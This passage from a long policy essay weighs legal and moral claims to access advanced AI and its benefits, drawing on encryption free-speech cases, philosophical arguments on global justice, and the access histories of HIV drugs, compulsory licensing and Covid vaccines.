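American courts faced a similar question about computer code. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The United States then classed encryption software as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to export his program, which in practice included posting it online. He sued, arguing that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

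A district judge agreed with him, and in May 1999 a federal appeals panel did too, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other precisely, as mathematicians use equations. It therefore ruled that officials could not demand a licence before publication under rules that gave them almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no review by a court. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for operating a machine.

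*Bernstein v. United States*, which people still cite as the case that made code speech, is not a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available encryption code. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government indicated that it would not enforce them against him. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), however, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, while accepting that what the code does can affect how far the government may regulate it.

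Bernstein and Fouchier both ended up free to publish, but neither got a lasting ruling on whether he had needed permission. Governments can avoid such a ruling by giving in to the person who sues. The United States never ratified the Covenant, so AI developers there will find free speech a more useful argument against a publication ban than the right to science. The free speech argument works best for papers and training code. The 1999 reasoning in Bernstein's case applies poorly to model weights, because they are long files of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea.

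### The cryptographic flaws that two developers kept back

Encryption was in dispute again in December 2026, but this time the developers withheld the information. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while separately testing unreleased models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Everyone should therefore switch to these standards sooner, and the companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

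Article 4 does not apply directly here, because a company that decides to keep its own discovery secret is not a state limiting a right. The same would have been true of *Science* if its editors had rejected Fouchier's paper. The government did have a role, however, and if officials had left the companies no real choice, the state would be responsible for the secrecy. It would then fail the test immediately unless a law provided for it. Nothing in the companies' statement indicates such pressure.

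With a proper law, a state that has joined the Covenant would have a good case for ordering the same secrecy, though I wouldn't go so far as to predict that most courts would agree. The secrecy is meant to give defenders time, which benefits anyone who uses a bank or a hospital. It is also partial. The hospital network's technicians need to know which encryption to replace and what to replace it with, and they can learn both without seeing the attack. Secrecy without an end date would be harder to defend, because the justification weakens as people switch to new encryption. In the meantime, independent cryptographers cannot check the findings or look for related flaws. Sharing the details with a vetted group of them, along the lines of Enemark's permit, would be less restrictive than keeping everything inside two companies and one government.

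Anthropic's earlier conduct shows that a less restrictive policy can work for some findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a very common cipher. The attacks didn't affect any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers nothing to exploit immediately. A ban limited to findings that endanger systems in use would be much easier to justify than a general ban on publishing cryptographic attacks.

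The strongest objection is to going further and restricting the research itself. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published the day before the companies' statement, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time but opposes slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would mean less reason to trust it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in defence of their own testing.

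Her point about containment also counts against long secrecy. The weaknesses have always existed, and two companies found them separately within months, so a third party may well find them too. Under the Article 4 test, that would limit how much benefit a state could claim from an order to withhold, and for how long. A short delay can still be useful, because an attacker would need time to rediscover the method, and defenders can use that time.

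The companies' own researchers might have the clearest complaint under General Comment 25, if their contracts stop them from publishing what they found. The committee wants such contracts to be proportionate and to credit researchers for their work, as well as to meet the public-interest condition. A clause that delays publication until the world's banks have changed their encryption would probably meet that standard, but one that lets an employer hide a flaw indefinitely to protect its reputation would not.

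## Is everyone morally owed a share of AI's benefits?

The Covenant gives a patient in Ethiopia no direct claim on France and no claim at all on OpenAI. The patient could still have a moral claim on both, because moral claims don't depend on treaties. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology.

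The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died for lack of them. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker copy it for free.

### Benefit without possession

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define advanced technology as technology that could transform much of life and create enormous value. They expect AI to qualify but don't assume it will. A material benefit is a good or service that a person is in a position to experience, so a free chatbot is not a material benefit to the two billion people who have no internet connection.

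A claim to share in AI's benefits is different from a claim to govern the technology or to have its risks controlled. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think those other claims are probably valid too, but they don't defend them. A claim to benefit also doesn't entitle anyone to hold the technology, since the benefit may come through a clinic or a government, or as a share of the profits. A patient's claim to a diagnosis, for instance, doesn't include access to the model's weights.

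They call their view largely "mechanism agnostic" because the best way to share a technology is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the technology's value and risks. Even ordinary sales may be enough if the price doesn't keep people out. This flexibility makes the claim easier to accept but also easier to evade, since a developer that refuses one way of sharing can always say it prefers another.

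*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that communities should help design and govern AI, not merely consume it, because AI systems influence decisions about their jobs, healthcare and policing. This goes further than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim, which a donor could satisfy in full without giving the recipients any say in how AI is designed or governed.

### The five arguments

| Argument | Who has a claim | Does it end once basic needs are met? |
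|---|---|---|
| Human rights and essential goods | People whose basic rights are unfulfilled | Yes |
| Beneficence | Anyone the technology could help | No |
| Luck of birth | Anyone with worse prospects because of where they were born | No, it lasts as long as the inequality |
| Shared stock of knowledge | Everyone who contributes to it, which in practice means everyone | No |
| Unjust global economic institutions | Everyone living under the rules of the world economy | Only on theories of justice that ask for no more than a decent minimum |

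The human rights argument starts from people's rights to essentials such as food, health and education. If a technology is necessary to secure those rights, people have a claim to it that can override its owner's wish for exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most present uses of AI are not necessary in this sense, but they argue that AI may still be the best feasible means, since foreign aid comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades. They point to mobile phones, which improved education and public health in poor countries without those obstacles. But AI in a clinic often needs more support than a phone does, as the Indian eye-screening programme showed, so the claim that it is the best means needs evidence in each case. The duty to provide it falls first on the patient's own state. If that state fails to provide it, the duty may pass to whoever is most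 able to help, possibly the developer.

Beneficence is the duty to do good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a mild version of this duty, which says that if you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you should. They do not need the stronger view, held by some philosophers, that we must always do whatever has the best overall results. A critic will object that advanced AI is very expensive to build. They answer that the expense is small relative to the possible gains, but admit that some philosophers consider the absolute size of the sacrifice instead. They could also have distinguished the cost of building a model from the much lower cost of sharing it, although sharing may reduce the developer's income.

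The argument from luck holds that fortunate people have a responsibility to reduce unfair inequalities, whoever caused them. One such inequality is that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Libertarians reply that bad luck wrongs nobody and so creates no duty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly respond that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, which won't persuade anyone who rejects the premise. They have a better answer to why the fortunate should share technology when they could send money. Technology shapes people's later opportunities, and rich countries aren't sending enough money anyway. But the same reluctance could keep those countries from sharing technology.

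The knowledge argument fits AI especially well. Developers draw on ideas that people have built up over millennia, and on today's schools, laboratories, power grids and mines. Anyone who takes so much from a joint effort should give something back. One objection is that people owe nothing for benefits that simply reach them, as street lighting reaches a passer-by. The reply is that developers actively collect public text on an industrial scale and train models on it. It is harder to show that a farmer on a remote island contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the argument may not cover everyone unless natural resources belong to all of humanity. But they say that wide sharing is the best approximation because nobody can trace individual contributions. The argument supports a share of the income from AI better than a right to the models' weights.

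The last argument is about the rules of the world economy. Many philosophers think that principles of justice apply to a country's major institutions because these organise cooperation, coerce people and shape their lives without their consent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy does all of this too, and unjustly. For example, trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries while destabilising those in poor ones. Technology developers profit from the system and have unusual power to improve people's lives, so they share the responsibility for putting it right. The strongest objection is that this kind of justice applies only within a state.

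Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that their argument can be outweighed by other reasons, and they don't say what any particular developer must release. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share AI's benefits, but they don't write on its behalf.

### Property and the inventor's return

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), defends much stronger property rights. In his view, people may take ownership of unowned things as long as this doesn't leave others worse off than if they were still free to use them. He calls this condition the Lockean proviso, after the philosopher John Locke. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, even to people who need it to stay alive, because he hasn't taken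 anything from them.

An AI developer resembles the researcher more than the owner of the water hole, because training a model on public text leaves the text available to everyone else. Chips are less clear-cut, since other people can't use the ones in a company's data centre, but Nozick doubts that ordinary market purchases would ever violate the proviso.

He does limit inventors' rights. A patent shouldn't stop people who invent the same thing independently, and it should expire around when somebody else would have invented it. Since open models trail the best closed ones by months, that would suggest a very short patent on a model. But the limit hardly matters for weights, because developers protect them by keeping them secret, which doesn't prevent anyone from training a rival model.

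Gabriel and Kasirzadeh ask why everyone else should have to leave something alone because one person invented it. This is a good challenge to patents but a weaker one to secrecy, because a developer can keep a file on its own servers while requiring little of others except that they not steal it. The duty to help people in need is a better reply to Nozick, since it can apply even to things a person rightfully owns.

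Inventors also have a more moderate claim to a fair return on their effort, skill and investment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this claim because they think some people may deserve more than others and that returns keep innovation going. They reject only a claim to exclusive benefit, and they give no formula for how large the inventors' share or the public's should be.

Nozick also provides an argument for some sharing. He holds that people who protect themselves by prohibiting others from doing something risky must compensate them for the resulting disadvantage. A government that banned an open model on safety grounds might then owe the hospital network a safe replacement. On his view, a company that declined to release its own model would owe nothing, because it hasn't prohibited anything.

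### Does justice stop at the border?

Thomas Nagel, in *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), the Spanish translation of a 2005 essay, accepts that we owe everyone respect for their basic rights and rescue from extreme need. He denies that we owe everyone equal opportunity or a fair share of wealth. In his view, those stronger duties exist only among fellow citizens, because a state forces laws on its members and makes those laws in their name, so it has to justify arbitrary inequalities to them. He gives the example of immigration policy. Border rules can greatly affect foreigners, but nobody expects foreigners to accept these rules as their own, so a country need not give their interests equal weight if it respects their human rights. A rule against exporting AI chips looks very similar to these border rules.

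If Nagel is right, a patient who will die without an AI diagnosis has a claim on rich countries, but a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI doesn't. On his view, the arguments from luck and from economic institutions fail, while the human rights argument largely holds, as does the part of the beneficence argument that concerns rescue.

Nagel found the choice difficult and admitted that his position is convenient for people in rich countries. In the Pomona College class notes *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a student and a professor wondered whether his position gives people under a dictatorship a weaker claim to equality than people in a democracy, since they are less responsible for their laws. That result would be perverse, and Nagel tries to avoid a similar problem with colonies by counting laws as made in people's name if they are supposed to serve those people's interests. But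 the more loosely he defines "made in people's name", the easier it becomes to include international institutions.

*Justice, authority, and the world order* takes that route, accepting that justice requires political authority but arguing that bodies such as the World Trade Organization now have it. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, also reject Nagel's conclusion but favour global principles somewhat weaker than those that apply within a state. This middle position seems more plausible than either extreme. It gives poorer countries a good complaint when binding trade rules exclude them from a technology, and a weaker one when a company keeps its model secret.

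### The claim not to be endangered

People who would suffer if criminals misused a widely released model have a moral claim too. The philosopher Henry Shue calls a right basic if people need it to enjoy all their other rights. He argues in the chapter *Security and Subsistence* that physical security, including protection from murder and assault, is a basic right, and that the justification for a right to subsistence is equally good. Subsistence covers clean air and water, food, clothing, shelter and minimal preventive healthcare.

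In his notes to *Basic Rights*, Shue says that people can enjoy any one of these rights only if they enjoy them all. He also reports the objection that somebody without guaranteed food could still enjoy the right not to be tortured. A defender might answer that people desperate for food are easily pressured into giving up their other protections.

If Shue is right, safety from future AI-assisted attacks is a right and not just a policy goal, so a right of access to AI doesn't automatically override it. But a government can't automatically put security above basic healthcare either. The strength of a person's claim to AI depends largely on what they want it for. A claim to a triage assistant for a dangerously understaffed ward may rank equally with a stranger's claim to security, while a start-up's wish for a more capable model doesn't.

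Rights of equal rank don't always carry equal weight in a decision, because the probability and size of the harm also matter. Shue has in mind a guarantee against standard threats, since a right to protection from every conceivable risk would forbid driving. Cyberattacks on hospitals are already a standard threat, but an AI-assisted pandemic isn't, although it could kill far more people. Someone who objects to a release should therefore show how much danger it adds, just as someone who demands access should show what they need it for.

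Sceptics about global justice accept the claim not to be endangered, which gives it one advantage over the claim to benefit. Nagel thinks that rights against violence apply everywhere and that states may expect to be left alone only if they don't harm others. Nozick's compensation principle assumes that people may sometimes prohibit risky conduct. Neither believes that everyone in the world is entitled to a share of AI's profits.

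The people in danger may also gain very little from the release. Criminals could use a model to attack a hospital that has two technicians and never downloaded the model itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that developers may owe compensation to people they expose to risk, which is a further reason to share the gains. Such payments could fund better defences, but they can't compensate people who have been killed.

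However, security is sometimes a reason to give access. A post on Oxford University Press's blog repeats Shue's point that protecting even "negative" rights, such as the right not to be attacked, takes positive action by police and courts. Protecting a hospital's software likewise requires someone to find and repair its flaws. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AI as a threat to the right to life but also cites a UNESCO recommendation that states use AI to protect that right. The hospital could fairly say that refusing it the flaw-finding tool puts its patients in danger. But a claim to benefit from the tool doesn't include a claim to possess it, so the supplier could keep the tool and provide the repairs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept restrictions on dual-use knowledge but expect developers to deliver the benefits in another form, which a supplier fails to do if it withholds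 the tool and repairs nothing.

### Dependence on whoever holds the technology

A recipient of repairs or other services still depends on the supplier. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will, even if it never does. A foreign company that can switch off a hospital's software has this kind of power, however generous it is.

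Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list non-domination as a further argument for their claim, since wide access may stop some people from imposing their will on others. They also cite Adam Smith's observation that people in eighteenth-century Britain needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to meet others as equals, and suggest that access to technology plays a similar role today. They don't develop the non-domination argument, and it fits badly with leaving open how the benefits are shared. A supplier can deliver every benefit for years while keeping the power to stop. Recipients who want to end that power need either a copy of the AI system that they control or an enforceable say over the supplier.

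The best reply is that wide release also spreads the power to dominate. A gang that can shut down a hospital's computers until it receives a ransom has more power over the hospital than most software companies do. A downloaded model also wouldn't put the hospital on equal terms with a company that has a better model and far more chips. It would give the hospital some valuable independence, but little ability to check the company's power.

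Contracts, courts and public oversight could restrain the supplier without spreading the dangerous capability. But a hospital in a poor country will often struggle to enforce such rules against a foreign company, and even more against that company's government. This is a good reason to give the nurses a local copy of a harmless model, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of the flaw-finding tool. A national agency with guaranteed access to that tool could make the hospital less dependent on the supplier without also equipping the hospital's attackers.

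## What did the campaigns for HIV drugs and Covid vaccines win?

Hospitals in poor countries depended on foreign companies for life-saving technology long before AI. In 2000, the drugs that kept people with HIV alive cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year, and very few Africans with the virus were taking them, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs*. The leading combination now costs less than $45 a year in poorer countries, and about three quarters of all people with HIV receive treatment. HIV drugs are the most encouraging precedent for wider access to AI. Covid vaccines are a discouraging one, because poorer countries had much the same legal rights but got far less.

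### What a patent does, and what TRIPS changed

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, selling or importing an invention for a limited period, in exchange for publishing a description of it. Many pills are cheap to make, so their price depends mostly on whether anyone else may make them. Correa (2018), in *Flexibilities provided by the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, gives the example of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C treatment. It cost up to $84,000 per patient where it was patented, and he expected it to cost less than $300 where it was not.

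Countries used to decide for themselves whether to allow patents on medicines. In the mid-twentieth century, half the members of the main patent treaty refused to grant patents on medicines, farm technologies or both, as Baker recounts in *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation* (2025). India's patent law of 1970 excluded medicines, which allowed Indian companies to build a large business in generics, cheap copies of other companies' drugs.

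TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, took most of that choice away. Nearly every WTO member now had to grant patents of at least 20 years in all fields of technology, including medicine. Members also had to protect trade secrets and some of the test data that companies give to drug regulators. Rich countries had first sought stronger rules at the UN's intellectual property agency, but the talks stalled because poorer countries wanted to copy technology, as many rich countries had done when they were industrialising. The rich countries then moved the subject into trade negotiations, where health authorities were largely absent. Most of them learned what TRIPS meant for medicines only after the negotiations were over, according to *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health* (Syam, Munoz and colleagues, 2021).

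TRIPS kept several exceptions, which trade lawyers call flexibilities. Developing countries without drug patents, such as India, could wait until 2005 to introduce them, and the least developed countries can ignore drug patents until at least 2033. Any government may exempt research. It may also allow parallel imports, which means buying a patented drug in another country where its maker charges less. It may also issue a compulsory licence, which lets someone make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent.

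### The lawsuit against South Africa

At the end of the 1990s, South Africa had one of the world's highest rates of HIV infection. When its government passed a law that allowed parallel imports of medicines, 39 drug companies and trade associations sued, and the United States threatened trade sanctions. They did so even though parallel imports were one of the exceptions TRIPS allowed.

The campaigners also had to persuade people who weren't defending patents. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* recounts how UN agencies, academics and major donors argued that poor countries should spend their money on preventing HIV rather than treating it. The argument had merit when treatment cost $10,000 per patient, because a health ministry could prevent many infections for the same amount. Patient groups in South Africa, Brazil, Thailand and elsewhere replied that the price had to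 come down.

Five companies offered poorer countries discounts in May 2000, but generic makers charged much less, according to *Driving a decade of change*. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Indian companies competed on price and put several drugs into a single pill. Combining drugs was harder in countries with drug patents, because different companies held the patents on the ingredients.

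Cipla's offer showed how much of the old price came from the lack of competition. The trial in Pretoria opened the next month, amid demonstrations in several countries, and the companies withdrew their case in April. Eba Nguema (2026), in *Access to Medicines and Intellectual Property*, attributes the withdrawal to media pressure. In July the United States dropped a WTO complaint against Brazil's law on compulsory licences. As with Fouchier's flu paper and Bernstein's encryption program, the resisting side gave way before any court had settled the legal question.

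### The Doha Declaration

African governments wanted more than a victory in one lawsuit, so in June 2001 they took the dispute to the WTO. They and other developing countries asked all members to confirm that governments could use the exceptions. Rich countries replied that patents help public health by funding research. That November, WTO ministers in Doha adopted a declaration that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health".

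The Doha Declaration confirms that each country may choose its own grounds for issuing a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency. Syam and colleagues explain that a country disputing the emergency has to prove its case. The United States had wanted to restrict the declaration to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but gave way. Developing countries gave up their proposal that members promise not to threaten sanctions against a government that was protecting public health, and the final text contains no such promise.

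The omission mattered because the pressure continued. *Reigniting the Spirit of the Doha Declaration* (Thrasher, 2024) describes how the US trade office kept criticising countries in an annual watch list for doing what the declaration allowed. India issued a compulsory licence for a cancer drug in 2012, the US reacted fiercely, and India had not issued another by early 2024. When Colombia considered a licence for a leukaemia drug in 2016, the pressure included an American threat to withdraw from the country's peace process. The declaration mostly restated rights that countries already had, and it couldn't protect them from retaliation outside the WTO.

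### When the patients' own government was the obstacle

Soon after the South African government stood up to the drug companies in court, a patients' movement called the Treatment Action Campaign sued it under the right to healthcare in the country's constitution. The case concerned nevirapine, an HIV drug that reduces the risk that a mother will infect her baby during birth. The manufacturer had offered the drug free for five years, but the government supplied it only at a few pilot sites.

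In July 2002, the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled for the campaign. It found that the government had acted unreasonably by withholding the drug from public hospitals where the attending doctor thought it necessary, and by having no timetable for a national programme. The court ordered the government to extend the drug to other hospitals and clinics and to provide counsellors, according to ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*. However, it refused to recognise a separate minimum core of the right to healthcare, as the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does, and instead asked whether the government's policy was reasonable.

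This is the most useful precedent for a patient who wants AI from a health ministry, but its facts unusually favoured the claimants. The drug cost the government nothing, treatment took only one dose each for mother and baby, and many hospitals already had the staff to give it. A triage assistant needs computers, a support contract and someone to check its advice, so a ministry could more easily argue that a slow rollout is reasonable.

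In 2003, two drug companies settled a complaint to South Africa's competition authority about their HIV drug prices by agreeing to license generic makers. Kenya's High Court later held that intellectual property rights must give way when protecting them is likely to endanger lives.

### How a compulsory licence works

Suppose a health ministry wants a cheaper version of a patented HIV drug. A local manufacturer normally has to ask the patent holder for a voluntary licence first, on reasonable commercial terms, and allow a reasonable time for an answer. This step isn't required in an emergency or if the drug is for public clinics. If the talks fail, the government authorises the manufacturer to make the drug and sets a payment to the patent holder. TRIPS requires "adequate" payment, and governments often choose a small percentage of the wholesale price. The patent holder can keep selling its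 own version and can ask a court or another higher authority to review the licence and the payment.

Some drugs have several patents, and an ordinary licence has to cover each one. The manufacturer also needs the drug regulator's approval. Some trade agreements stop the regulator from relying on the original company's trial data for a period of years, so a copy may stay off the market even after the patent problem is solved. Eba Nguema adds that many African governments have never properly written the exceptions into their own law, which they could do without anyone's permission.

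### Why hardly anyone used the export route

A country without a drug factory can't use a licence to manufacture, but it can license imports. If the drug is also patented in the exporting country, the exporter needs a second licence from its own government. Under TRIPS, a manufacturer working under a compulsory licence had to supply mainly its home market, so a Canadian factory could send Rwanda only the smaller part of its output.

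The ministers in Doha asked for an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002. WTO members agreed on one in 2003 and made it a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017. It allows production entirely for export, but requires separate licences for each country and product, and possibly for each quantity. The governments have to notify the WTO, and the manufacturer has to make its pills or packaging look different to prevent resale in richer markets. Baker calls the procedures labyrinthine, and few manufacturers will go through them for one small order.

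Only one of the five recorded attempts to use this route succeeded, and it took nearly four years to get a Canadian-made combination HIV drug to Rwanda. In 2021 Bolivia tried to get a Covid vaccine from Canada the same way, but Canadian law allowed such exports only for products on an official list, and Canada hadn't added Covid vaccines to it.

The low number doesn't prove that the rule left many patients without HIV drugs. Governments could often buy generics from countries where the drug had no patent, especially India, without using the special route. That alternative is shrinking, because India has had to grant patents on new medicines since 2005.

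### Counting the licences

Dunn, ’t Hoen and colleagues (*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines*, 2026) found 149 cases they could verify between 2001 and 2024 in which someone requested, planned or issued a compulsory licence for a medicine.

| Countries | Cases | Licence issued | No licence | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 43 | 18 | 23 | 2 |
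| Developing | 94 | 61 | 26 | 7 |
| Least developed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Observers at the WTO | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 149 | 91 | 49 | 9 |

They also found 46 occasions on which countries, most of them among the least developed, announced that they would set drug patents aside. Of these announcements, 34 concerned only HIV drugs and 12 covered all medicines, and all 46 were made before 2010. Together with four uses of other exceptions, they bring the total to 199.

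The threat of a compulsory licence was often enough to get an offer from the patent holder. Of the 49 cases that ended without a compulsory licence, 23 did so because the patent holder made an offer: 14 discounts, eight voluntary licences and one donation. About three quarters of all attempts produced either a compulsory licence or an offer. That figure probably overstates how well the system worked, because it leaves out governments that were too frightened to try, and governments that issued a licence didn't always buy the drug under it. Campaigners did much worse when they had to start the process. Of 32 cases that began with a civil society campaign, three led to a licence and eight to a discount or donation.

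Compulsory licences have since become harder to get. Governments issued them in 70% of cases up to 2016 but in only a third of the 36 cases since, although a quarter of those 36 are still pending. Rich countries' share of cases rose from 15% in the decade to 2014 to 54% in the next, as prices for cancer and rare-disease drugs climbed and Covid arrived. Dunn complains in Medicines Law & Policy's *Legal tools that lower medicines prices have expanded access to medicines* that rich countries seem to use these tools while trying to keep poorer ones from doing so.

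### The Medicines Patent Pool and its limits

One reason for the decline is that companies began to license HIV drugs voluntarily. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, negotiates with patent holders for licences that let generic manufacturers make a drug and sell it in an agreed list of countries. The patent holder keeps its markets in rich countries, while several generic manufacturers compete in poor ones. The pool has negotiated more than 30 licences for essential medicines and now covers diseases besides HIV.

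*Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that voluntary licences work better than compulsory ones because the company granting the licence also teaches its partners how to make the drug. The best evidence it cites is a 2019 comparison, which found that hepatitis C treatment rose significantly more in countries covered by voluntary licences than in similar countries without them. It also says that several governments threatened compulsory licences for Tamiflu, an antiviral that was complicated to make, during the 2005 bird flu scare. None got extra supplies that way, and supply grew only after the manufacturer, Roche, licensed partners in China and India.

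But Roche did so after the threats, so the episode may equally show that a threat can produce a voluntary licence. Voluntary and compulsory licences seem to complement each other, because a company has more reason to negotiate when a government could act without it. Voluntary licences have a weakness, though, because the company chooses which countries to include and often leaves out middle-income countries that might pay more. Colombia lacked access to cheap generic dolutegravir, a leading HIV drug, and issued a compulsory licence for it in 2023.

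Someone also had to pay for the drugs made under licence. The Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, bought generics in enormous quantities. Patients had become less dependent on drug companies, but they still depended on donors. In early 2025 the United States announced a halt to PEPFAR's funding, though it later made limited exceptions.

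### Permission to copy a vaccine is not enough

A year after the first Covid vaccines came into use, health workers worldwide had given about 9 billion doses, only 1% of them in low-income countries. Rich countries had ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had planned for 2021. Patents were a smaller part of the problem than they had been with HIV drugs, though campaigners blamed them again.

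Most HIV drugs are small molecules. A competent chemist can analyse the pill, make the same molecule and show a regulator that the body absorbs it in the same way. The vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a strand of genetic instructions, inside tiny droplets of fat. Whether the vaccines work depends on exactly how the factory makes and mixes the ingredients, so regulators examine the process as well as the product. Li and Guo (2025) note that a manufacturer working from patent descriptions may fail even after spending heavily. Much of what it needs is know-how, unpatented practical knowledge that companies keep as trade secrets.

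In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid vaccine patents during the pandemic, yet no independent company had a copy ready for use in 2021. The promise didn't remove every legal risk, because other firms also held relevant patents. But even with no legal risk, a manufacturer would still have had to work out how to make the vaccine.

Companies could transfer know-how quickly when they wanted to. Moderna had a Swiss contractor making its vaccine within months. According to Baker, drug companies signed more than 450 manufacturing agreements during the pandemic, but nearly all were for contract work under the originator's control. Most of that work was filling vials with vaccine made elsewhere.

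In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a hub in Cape Town to learn mRNA technology and teach it to manufacturers in 14 other low- and middle-income countries. Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech declined to help. Scientists at the South African company Afrigen worked from public information instead, and in early 2022 they made small batches of a vaccine modelled on Moderna's. This showed that poorer countries could learn the technology without the companies' help, but by then rich countries had been vaccinating for more than a year.

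Manufacturers were short of materials as well as know-how. Vaccine factories need specialised filters, plastic bags for their tanks and ingredients that few suppliers make, and the United States gave its own manufacturers priority for some of these. COVAX relied heavily on India's largest vaccine maker, but India stopped vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 when infections surged at home, and no change to patent law would have released those doses.

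CSIS concludes that intellectual property is rarely the main obstacle and that countries should build factories and partnerships. A patent licence can't create a factory, but know-how was scarce partly because the companies refused to share it, and trade secrets are intellectual property too. Baker suspects that the companies wanted to avoid future competitors in other uses of mRNA, such as cancer treatment.

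A closed AI model is more like an mRNA vaccine than an HIV pill, because its developer keeps the essential part secret. But a vaccine maker that hands over its documents still has to train the recipient's staff, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can run a model soon after obtaining its weights. A country that wants to build its own models would still need to acquire the know-how. For a country that only wants to run one, an order compelling the developer to release the weights would achieve far more than a patent licence, and the developer could never undo the release.

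### The narrow waiver of 2022

India and South Africa had proposed a much broader remedy in October 2020, when they asked the WTO to suspend patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property rights for Covid products until the pandemic was under control. In May 2021 the United States unexpectedly supported negotiations on a waiver for vaccines. European governments and the drug industry resisted, and WTO members didn't agree on a text until June 2022, when vaccines were no longer scarce.

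The agreed waiver covered only patents on vaccines. Its most useful provision let a manufacturer with a compulsory licence export unlimited amounts of vaccine to developing countries. Thrasher thinks the rest did little more than clarify existing rights. Members gave themselves six months to consider adding tests and treatments. The United States then asked its International Trade Commission for a study, which took ten months, and the members never agreed on the extension.

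Opponents of the extension argued that countries hardly used the exceptions they already had. Thrasher replies that complicated rules and political pressure explain the low use. Both may be true, but the waiver was a poor test of either view because it came too late and didn't cover trade secrets.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

After the pandemic, governments tried to agree on terms for sharing before the next emergency. At the World Health Assembly in May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement. WHO describes it as legally binding, but states can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the products made from them. After that, 60 states must ratify it before it takes effect.

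The agreement provides for technology transfer on "mutually agreed" terms, which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken", so no company has to teach anyone how to make a vaccine. Because the footnote also preserves states' rights under other treaties, a government may still issue a compulsory licence.

The annex could achieve more, because drug companies need samples and genetic sequences of new viruses, and many of these come from poorer countries. Under the planned system, countries would share them quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices.

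Governments missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models. African states want countries to keep control of the samples and raw data they supply, and want users to accept firm obligations from the start. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases and allow several ways to participate. Both models include binding contracts, but they differ on when the obligations should begin and whom they should cover. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small firms and tempt users to get samples elsewhere.

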